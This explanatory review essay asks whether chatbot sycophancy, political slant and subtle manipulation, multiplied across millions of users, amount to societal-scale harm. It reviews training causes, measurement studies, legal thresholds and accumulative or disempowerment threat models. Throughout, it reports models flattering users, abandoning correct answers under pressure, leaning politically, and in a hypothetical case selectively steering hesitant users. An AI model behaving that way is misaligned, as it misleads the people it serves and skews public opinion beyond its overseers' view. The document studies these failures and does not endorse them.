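# Whether mass use turns small chatbot misbehaviour into a societal-scale risk

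## What small chatbot misbehaviour is, and why scale might matter

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which its developer trains first on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and then to give useful answers. Much of the worry about these models concerns dramatic failures, such as a model helping somebody make a weapon or resisting its developer's control. But there are also smaller failures. A model may be cooperative and accurate in nearly everything and still flatter some users, lean to one side on some political topics, or nudge certain people without telling them. One such answer would not be a disaster, but a single model may hold hundreds of millions of conversations, and people disagree about whether these small failures add up to harm to society as a whole.

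This kind of failure is called user-level narrow misalignment, or a "quirk" for short. An otherwise cooperative model behaves in unwanted ways, but only with certain users, topics or styles of conversation. Three invented examples show how much quirks can vary.

A man tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and that his wife, who objects, never supports him. The model replies that following a passion takes courage, and asks nothing about the restaurant's accounts. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. A model should agree with users who are right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.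 A model can also be sycophantic when the user has made no factual claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspective and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling her she did what was right for her after she wrote that she thinks she did something wrong.

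In the second case, a student asks for a summary of the debate on rent control. The model sets out the objections at length and gives the supporters' case one sentence. Every statement in the answer may be true. If the model does this regularly, it has a political slant, meaning a consistent lean in how it answers, frames or edits contested political matters. A single lopsided answer is not a slant, and neither is an established fact that embarrasses one party. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, sets a standard of balanced information, neutral terms and factual accuracy for political topics. A model's slant can vary by topic. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot design, reports that most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, but that the same model can stand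 further right on immigration and further left on reproductive rights.

The last case is a model that answers most questions about a coming referendum even-handedly, but with users who write hesitantly and thank it for its guidance, it dwells on the dangers of one outcome and leaves out those of the other. This is subtle manipulation, which means influencing people by hiding the aim or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons they could examine. Anthropic's rule of thumb for spotting it is to ask whether the person would be upset to learn of the influence.

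Models treat users differently depending on the information in their context about each one, so selective steering of this sort is possible, even though it sounds the most far-fetched of the three. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a set of prepared messages that invited undue agreement. When they placed a profile of the matching user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. The study measured flattery, not the pursuit of a hidden aim, but it makes it a practical possibility that only some users would ever encounter a given quirk.

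### Why training can reward flattery

Chatbot flattery is unintended and is usually blamed on preference training, which trains a model towards answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, prefer. In outline, the developer starts with a model that has already learned from text and example answers. People then compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they like better, though AI judges now make some of these comparisons. A second system, the preference model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score any answer. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. People mostly prefer true answers, but they also like to be told they are right, so this procedure can reward flattery.

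The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested five assistants of the time and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, and backed down from correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" One early Claude model wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy could fall by as much as 27%.

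They then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. A language model marked each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, or closer to the user's own views. A regression estimated how much each feature counted:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does; α is the weight of that feature in people's choices; and σ turns the sum into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. In the same data, people also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

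Optimising against a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of several sampled answers. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have caused some of the sycophancy.

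Newer work further weakens the simple story, because the preference for agreement depends a good deal on whom the developer asks, and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three sets of human comparisons, including the one that Sharma's group had used. In that set, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from an open website where users compare models, and only 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the website's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country annotators leaned slightly against it. If agreement usually earns reward because users are usually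 right, a model might also learn to agree in general, even when they are wrong.

Automated judges can also push models towards inappropriate agreement. The Meta team trained a small model under scoring rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and it was 2.95 percentage points more prone to inappropriate agreement than under rules that played those values down. The team chose those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, so the figure illustrates a mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is. Commercial incentives may push the same way, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' research rated flattering answers more highly and were more willing to return.

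### One habit, applied to everyone

In 2026 chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini had hundreds of millions of users each week, according to Ghosh and colleagues, who cite the two companies' own publications from that year. These figures are little help in estimating how many users encounter any given quirk. Anthropic describes the vast majority of Claude's interactions as everyday work such as coding, writing and analysis, where a political slant would seldom come up. Even so, rare behaviour reaches many people at this scale. If 300 million people each hold one conversation a week and a quirk appears in one conversation in a thousand, 300,000 people encounter it every week, though this doesn't establish whether it affects them.

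Human advisers give bad advice in far greater numbers than that, so the size of the audience cannot be the whole worry. The other part is that the advice comes from one place. A million human advisers have a million different biases, and these largely cancel. If each adviser's bias is an independent draw with a typical size of 5 points on some opinion scale, the average bias across all of them has a typical size of 5 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.005 points. A model that leans by half a point leans by half a point for everyone it talks to, and adding more users does nothing to shrink it. The lean is a hundred times larger than the leftover human bias, although any one adviser is likely to be far more biased than the model. (Real advisers share newspapers, training and prejudices, so their biases cancel less well than this, and the contrast is less stark.)

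Anthropic makes the same point about its own product. The constitution describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", and recommends imagining a thousand different people sending the same message before settling on an answer. It also warns that a model that nudges people towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society compared with a single individual". This concern is based on the developer's reasoning rather than measurement. It does have some bearing on practice, since Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (22 January 2026), describes the text as a crucial part of training. The announcement also concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

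A single source also makes problems easier to fix. Nobody can retrain a million human advisers, but a developer can quickly replace a model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. A model's good behaviour also reaches everyone who uses it. If it corrects a common medical myth, it does so in every conversation where the myth comes up.

People who worry about scale think small nudges matter because they push many users in the same direction. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such nudges, like a selective choice of facts or an assumption built into the phrasing, can compound into considerable influence, often without the user noticing. A fraction of a percent can decide an election, but no user would notice a shift that small in their own thinking, and no single conversation would look like the cause. The weakness of this argument is that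 repeated nudges may not compound. They may instead fade between conversations or repeat what the user has already discounted, and we cannot determine which happens from a narrative review.

Those who expect the harm to stay small point out that a chatbot competes with family, colleagues, news and rival chatbots, and that its slant varies by issue and by model. They also expect users, journalists and researchers to catch large quirks, and developers to remove them. Small quirks are hard to catch, so the argument also assumes that they do little damage while they last. That may well be true, but it is an empirical question that depends on how long the effects persist and how quickly somebody notices, and the answer could differ between flattery and political slant.

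### A common push, or a push towards each user's own view

Slant and sycophancy would move a population's opinions in different ways. Suppose opinion on some policy is measured on a scale where zero means indifference, with half the users at +2 and half at −2. A slant that pushes everyone up by 0.1 moves them to +2.1 and −1.9, which raises the average by 0.1 and leaves the gap between the two camps at 4. Sycophancy of the same strength pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, to +2.1 and −2.1, which leaves the average at zero and widens the gap to 4.2.

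Sycophancy does shift the average a little when the camps are uneven. If 60% of people start at +2 and 40% at −2, the average rises by 0.02, a fifth of the shift the slant would cause. The difference is sharper in a vote, which counts only which side of zero each person is on. A slant can move undecided people across zero, whereas sycophancy only pushes people further towards the side they already favour, though it might prompt a lukewarm supporter to vote. A model can have both quirks at once, and they then reinforce each other for users who share its slant and work against each other for those who don't.

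Ghosh and colleagues discuss political bias and sycophancy together under the heading "Manufactured Consensus", and elsewhere warn that chatbots make people's views more alike. Each of these may happen somewhere, but when users are divided on a question, a model that entrenches every user's existing belief does not produce consensus. If an experiment reports only the average change in opinion, a thoroughly sycophantic model could appear harmless because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

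But flattery leaves the average opinion unchanged only when people already lean in different directions, as they do on rent control. In a quarrel with a spouse or a colleague, most people lean towards thinking themselves in the right, so flattery pushes most of them the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that it left people surer of their own case and less willing to make amends. Subtle manipulation does not inherently follow either pattern, because its direction depends on its aim.

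An assessment of the danger has to start by defining how large and lasting a harm must be to count as societal or catastrophic. The law and the laboratories' own safety rules provide some thresholds. The next steps are to find the misbehaviour, measure its effects on the people who encounter it, and add up those effects, counting rare severe cases and effects on political opinion separately. The final steps are to check whether the errors of different users and models go in the same direction, whether the effect reinforces itself, and whether anyone would notice and correct it in time.

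## Deciding what would count as societal-scale harm

People who disagree about whether chatbot quirks are dangerous often have different harms in mind. Some mean users losing their money or health after bad advice, some mean damage to elections and public trust, and some mean the end of civilisation. Evidence that settles the question for one group can fail to persuade the others, so it helps to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

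The simplest is widespread individual harm, where many people are each injured and the total harm is the sum of their injuries. Suppose the invented quirk from the last section, which reaches 300,000 people a week, causes serious harm to one in 10,000 of them. That makes 30 people a week, or about 1,560 a year. A car maker that found a fault this bad would recall the car, but the courts, schools and elections in these people's countries would keep working as before.

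Societal-scale harm changes how a society's institutions or shared beliefs work, beyond the sum of individual injuries. Suppose a chatbot's political slant moves a few voters in a thousand and changes the winner of a close election. No voter has suffered an identifiable injury. Whether even this counts as societal-scale harm is debatable, because close elections also depend on minor factors such as the weather, and voters can reverse the result next time. The case is much stronger if the slant tilts every close election the same way, since elections would then be a worse guide to what voters want.

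Catastrophic harm is harm of extreme size, such as mass death or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. For chatbot quirks, the main difficulty is judging whether the harm would last. Societies often reverse terrible decisions, so a gradual harm becomes catastrophic only if it damages their ability to reverse it.

A quirk can meet one of these bars without meeting the others. It could injure thousands of people without affecting an institution, or change the result of a vote without injuring anybody. The bars also require different evidence. A huge audience and a tiny rate of injury are enough to produce widespread individual harm, as the arithmetic above shows. That arithmetic cannot establish a catastrophe, which requires a further mechanism that stops a society from recovering. Evidence that quirks injure many people therefore does not show that they meet the other two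 bars.

### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Discussions of AI catastrophe usually feature one sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view, in which an extremely capable system acts abruptly and humanity either dies out or never recovers. An existential risk is a risk of either outcome. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. A healthier society would have survived the same event.

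Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI has already contributed to manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights, none of which ends civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust caused by years of fabricated media makes it harder to restore order. The cyberattack triggers the collapse in this story, and manipulation contributes by weakening the response. Most of that manipulation is deliberate, such as propaganda and deepfakes, so a chatbot that flatters people by accident would be a minor contributor at most.

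Kasirzadeh argues that a gradual route to catastrophe is coherent and would work differently from a sudden takeover. She draws on research into power grids and financial markets, where small local failures have spread through whole networks. She assumes that AI's harms will reinforce one another faster than people repair them, and that there is a critical threshold for them to cross, though she leaves locating it to other work. She considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but a poor example of a permanent collapse, since most economies recovered.

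She also compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission is minor and the total is not. The comparison is useful because it exposes what the argument needs. Carbon dioxide adds up because much of it stays in the air for centuries. Suppose that conversations with a chatbot add an amount *e* to some mistaken belief every week, and that a fraction *d* of whatever has built up fades every week. The accumulated effect *S* then follows

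S(next week) = (1 − d) × S(this week) + e

and levels off at e/d, where the weekly gain equals the weekly loss. If *e* is 0.1 points and nothing fades, a year of use adds 5.2 points and the total keeps growing. If 10% fades each week, the total never exceeds 1 point, however many years the conversations go on. A society with a breaking point at 3 points would reach it after 30 weeks without fading, and never with it. More users would not change this, because they would add people at 1 point without raising anybody above it. Whether quirks pose an accumulative risk thus depends heavily on how long their effects last, or on whether they feed on themselves, which this simple equation leaves out.

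Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to such accounts. They include feedback that makes the risks worse, he argues, but none that slows them down, such as a political movement against the technology. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for partial recoveries, although she still draws the overall trend towards fragility. Jedlička relies on historical analogies, which he offers as suggestive. If he is right, a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but he expects a backlash to bring serious conflict of its own.

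### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. States and companies serve people's interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. A government that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and officials has a reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over the work, that reason weakens. Where an institution already rewards results that people dislike, AI may pursue those results more efficiently. As people lose economic power, they also lose the political and cultural influence they would need to win it back. In the end, humanity permanently loses its influence over the institutions that govern its life.

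Kulveit and colleagues argue that being needed and being listened to are linked, and that a loss in one area spreads to others. They assume that AI will become able to replace people in nearly all of these roles. They also predict that people would then fail to reverse the process. This is a forecast about incentives with no past case to support it, and Jedlička's complaint applies more strongly here.

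Chatbot quirks play almost no part in this mechanism. Even if every chatbot were honest, AI could still replace workers and officials, and the argument would stand. A quirk could make matters worse by weakening the remedies. Voting is one remedy people would still have, and voters whom a chatbot has soothed or steered may not use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore gives reason to take slow routes to catastrophe seriously, but little reason to think that flattery or political slant is part of such a route.

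An older argument, which circulated among AI safety researchers before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, depends much more on what chatbots tell people. On this view, propaganda and advertising have a mixed record, and evolution should have left humans hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but they have limited time, whereas an AI companion or assistant is always available. If it gives good advice for months on matters its user can check, the user may begin to trust it on matters he can't, and let it choose and summarise his news. This can happen without the developer intending it, because training on customers' approval tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

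In the extreme version of this argument, ideologies hardly ever lose a member, because followers and their children hear only from assistants that support the ideology. Rival camps might become unable to cooperate, or one of them might rule indefinitely, and either outcome would be a catastrophe by the definition above. The incentives in this argument are well supported, and its account of training matches what researchers later found about sycophancy. But the claim that trust earned on everyday questions would carry over to politics and religion was a guess. The argument's proponents also granted that earlier alarms about media and public opinion had often been wrong, and they ranked the danger well below that of AI pursuing aims of its own.

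A more ordinary version of this scenario doesn't involve AI companions. If AI not very different from today's made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as persuasive, the ideologies of people with access to it would spread and become more entrenched. This is arguably the more plausible danger, but it comes from people using AI on purpose to censor and persuade, so it has little bearing on a chatbot bias that nobody chose.

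### Harm that no single answer reveals

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, focus more on why people overlook gradual harm than on where it ends. They coin the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers or identifiable incidents. Their example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges his distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read only that reply would have no reason to object. Over many sessions, however, the assistant keeps endorsing the same story and learns which explanations he accepts, and he finds it harder to consider any other.

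They give three reasons why such harm goes unnoticed. Investigators can copy a dangerous answer and study it, but a slow change in somebody's confidence leaves no comparable record. Causes are hard to establish, since using a chatbot may make a person isolated, or isolation may lead the person to use one. Measurement is also difficult, because researchers have to decide which outcome to track, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide a group of users who fare badly.

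Li and colleagues' central argument is hard to fault. A clean sample of answers does not show that a model is safe to talk to every day for a year. A social media feed can likewise show a person only one side even when every post in it is acceptable. But the argument is about missing evidence and does not establish whether the harm exists, as they acknowledge. They suspect that chatbots adapt to users more closely than feeds do, but label this a hypothesis. They also describe how flattery might encourage people to disclose more, which would make manipulation easier, but concede that no existing study establishes the whole chain. They do not treat every change in a user as harm, since a good assistant may leave somebody more confident or less lonely.

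Li and colleagues also use "accumulative" in a different sense from Kasirzadeh. She applies it to disruptions that build up across a society's economy, politics and armed forces, whereas they include harm that can build up within one person's conversations. If a million people each became a little more suspicious of their friends, the harm would be widespread but individual. It would become societal-scale only if the private suspicion changed something public, such as people's willingness to serve on juries or accept an election result.

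### What laws and company rules count

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, focuses on the kind of event that Li and colleagues think gets too much attention. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, notes further exclusions, including risks from information that is already public.

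This definition would exclude the 1,560 people in the earlier example, both because each is harmed in a separate incident and because flattery is not on the list. It would also exclude a slant that decided an election. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the law's main purpose is transparency, so that governments can track what advanced systems can do and how developers handle the worst risks. A narrow definition makes sense for that purpose, because an incident that hurts 50 people at once is easy to recognise and usually possible to trace.

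The EU's AI Act comes closer to defining societal-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition does not require anyone to die or the harm to happen all at once.

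The risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Flattery probably fails this test, since Sharma and colleagues found it in all five of the assistants they tested in 2023, and a weak model can praise a bad poem as warmly as a strong model can. Selective steering is more likely to pass if it takes an advanced model to work out from a few messages how to influence a particular person. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models wrote its safety rules for roughly 5 to 15 companies, and they defend limiting the duties to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

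That code is voluntary, and companies can use it to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which sets out the code's safety rules, singles out four risks for developers to examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed at whole populations or at people who make important decisions. The definition mentions extended conversations and people who cannot reasonably detect the influence, so it fits subtle manipulation well, but it fits flattery and unintended slant poorly because they are neither strategic nor targeted.

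Developers who sign the code must also consider risks beyond those four, such as risks to public mental health and democratic processes. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of users and a model's tendency to manipulate. These rules let a developer examine a quirk, but they probably also let the developer leave it out if it seems too minor.

The AI Act also has a much lower bar for a "serious incident", which can be a single death or serious harm to one person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. Some of the 1,560 cases could meet it. But this bar applies to each injury separately, so someone would still have to notice that the injuries had a common cause.

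OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, originally tracked persuasion alongside biological and cyber threats, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025. The revised rules track a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other measures, including its guidelines for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of covert influence operations. These measures may work well against propagandists, but the framework still doesn't track a slow harm that people could in principle reverse, even if nobody does.

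Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if somebody could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Unlike SB 53, the threshold covers influence that builds over a series of interactions. But it concerns what a model can do for somebody who wants to manipulate people, whereas a quirk is something a model does unasked. Because the change must be substantial, the threshold is also a poor fit for a nudge of a tenth of a point, even one that reaches every voter in a country.

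No regulator or developer in this group has set a threshold that clearly covers small, gradual and unintended effects on very many people. They had good reasons, since such effects are hard to measure, hard to trace to one company and quite possibly harmless. But a model can therefore pass all of these tests without anyone having checked whether its small faults add up to serious harm across all its users.

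### Would television count too?

An obvious objection to a lower bar is that it would cover nearly everything that influences people, making the category useless for deciding what to worry about. Television reached hundreds of millions of people, station owners had political views, and viewers watched for several hours a day. Search engines determine what much of the world reads first. If a slight lean at great scale counts as societal-scale harm, both have been doing such harm for decades.

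A definition of societal-scale harm that requires only wide reach and a slant would cover ordinary television, which is too broad. This objection is weaker against a definition that requires some change in how institutions or shared beliefs work, because such a definition should cover the worst of television and leave out the rest. A state broadcaster with a monopoly can keep a population ignorant of what its government does. Democracies have long treated broadcasting as powerful enough to need special rules. British broadcasters, for example, must report the news with due impartiality.

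Chatbots may also differ from older media in ways that matter. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier media were tools that needed people to make and use them, whereas AI can increasingly produce culture by itself. Li and colleagues add that a feed mostly selects and orders what others have made, while a chatbot can write a fresh answer to the objection its user has just raised. It may remember that objection next week, and it may advise the same person on work, health and marriage. Outsiders also have less chance to catch a chatbot's misbehaviour. Rival politicians can record a slanted news bulletin and complain about it, but hardly anyone except the user and the company can see a private conversation.

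These differences are in how the influence works, and they don't show that it is stronger. Some favour the chatbot, since a viewer can't ask a newsreader for the other side's best argument. What the chatbot replaces also matters. Somebody who swaps an hour of partisan television for an hour with a mildly slanted model may end up better informed.

Anyone who claims that a chatbot quirk causes societal-scale harm should have to show more than that it influences many people. They should be able to name the institution or shared belief that has changed, and show that it changed more than it would have without the chatbot, when people would have read, watched or heard other things. The change should also last long enough to affect decisions that a society makes together. A claim of catastrophe also needs a reason to think that the society could not repair the damage once it noticed.

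## Finding a quirk and estimating how often it occurs

Researchers have to find a quirk and estimate how often it occurs before they can show that it has changed an institution. One conversation is seldom enough to tell whether the quirk exists. If a chatbot tells a woman that her business plan is promising, it may be flattering her, or the plan may be good. To tell which, a tester needs to know what the chatbot would have said if she had called the plan a mistake. Most tests therefore use pairs of messages that differ in only one detail. Testers change the user's stated view to find sycophancy, the side that the request favours to find political slant, and something about the user to find targeted manipulation.

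### Changing only what the user believes

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a typical set of sycophancy tests. In one, the model answers a factual question, the user objects, and the tester counts how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Another counts how often the model repeats an opinion the user has just expressed. In a third, which tests for social sycophancy, a second model checks whether the answer validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise unchallenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment on ten models in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of their answers to classification tasks. Some of those changes may have been corrections, which is why testers count changes from right to wrong separately.

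Many questions have no agreed answer, and a second model can be a poor judge of flattery. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, offer a measure that avoids both problems. The tester takes a contested question, such as whether video games make children smarter, and picks one answer, say "yes", as the reference. One copy of the question ends with a remark that leans towards yes, and the other with a remark that leans towards no. Both remarks have the same grammatical form and express the same confidence, anywhere from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". The model must reply with a single word. After 500 questions, the tester counts how often it chose "yes" in each version and calculates

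S = log₁₀ [(P(yes, nudged towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes, nudged towards no) + τ)]

The constant τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. If the model chooses "yes" 60% of the time when nudged towards it and 30% when nudged away, the ratio is 2 and S is 0.30. A score of zero means the nudge made no difference, and a negative score means the model moved against it.

Bhalla and Gligorić applied this to six models and three sets of questions, and most scores were positive. On moral disputes from an online forum, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, so it gave the reference answer roughly 3.3 times as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times. Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain, and firm commands had the strongest effect. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted slightly against the nudges.

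The measure is good at showing which way a model moves, but the size of the score is harder to interpret. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, came when a user firmly told it which of two texts to prefer. By the published formula, this means it chose the reference text about 93% of the time when told to and never when told not to. A single exception in 500 would have cut the score to about 2.7. The score also depends on which answer the tester uses as the reference. A model that answers "yes" to 90% of questions after one nudge and 60% after the other scores 0.18 if the tester counts "yes" answers, but 0.60 if the tester counts "no" answers.

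One-word answers are also far from how people use chatbots. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns with a language model playing the user. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold, and about a third of the sycophantic failures were severe. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven became colder towards users, often severely so. A test that measured only sycophancy would have shown the improvement and missed the coldness.

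Sycophancy is easy to find in current models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave users more considerations in their favour than against, with no significant rise since 2024. How often sycophancy occurs is much less certain. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that results change substantially when the user's message is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and that few researchers have checked their automated judges against what people perceive as flattery.

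### Asking political questions from both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for political slant that uses pairs of matched requests. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help, one for each opposing side, such as help with the Democratic and the Republican position on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. The grader also records refusals and whether each answer mentions opposing views. The full test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics.

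Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of cases, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in only 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used its own model as the grader, so it also tried grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. High agreement does not prove that the graders are right, since two models can make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, unlike Anthropic's grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had requested. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions.

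For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while strongly charged liberal questions produced the most.

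OpenAI then applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. This kind of figure is the most useful for judging scale because it measures what users receive. At 100 million responses a day, it could mean up to 10,000 biased ones. But few responses are political, and if only one in a hundred were, up to 1% of political responses could be biased. Grading answers one at a time can also miss a slight lean, such as always giving 55% of the space to one side of a debate, because each answer looks acceptable by itself.

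Independent researchers have found slant much more widely by asking the public. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 of these evaluations, which compared answers head to head. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant and made people more willing to use the model.

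### Why the results disagree, and who chooses the middle

OpenAI's tiny share of biased responses and the public's verdict on nearly every model can both be right. OpenAI calculated its share across all of its traffic, while the survey covered only answers to contested political questions. OpenAI also judged neutrality against its own written rules and reference answers, whereas the survey relied on readers' perceptions. Anthropic tested whether a model treated two requests equally, which a model can do even if it leans left when nobody has asked it to take a side. This may be why xAI's models came second for perceived left slant in the survey, while Grok 4, a later xAI model, did very well on Anthropic's test.

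None of these standards is obviously correct. Readers may perceive a true statement as biased, and Hall concedes that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh perceptions. Equal treatment has a similar weakness when the evidence strongly favours one side. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, or agreed way to measure it. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that executives will decide which way models lean until better tools exist, and that the Trump administration, which demands AI "free from ideological bias", has not yet explained how to define or measure such bias. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions let outsiders object, but the company still makes the final decision.

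An average can also hide slant. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with American voters, legislators and judges. It finds that a small overall lean often results from extreme views on different topics that cancel out. Someone who asks only about immigration would get one of those views, not the average. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts. In 22.3% of pairs, one large Qwen model rejected the premise for one country but not the other. A grader who looked only at completed answers would miss this difference.

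The wording of the test also affects the result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight models a well-known political questionnaire in 300 variations. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all shifted the result considerably.

The most serious challenge to such questionnaires comes from *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026). The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to 14–43%. Adding the same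 sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised it to 85–93%, a much smaller change, although the share also had less room to rise.

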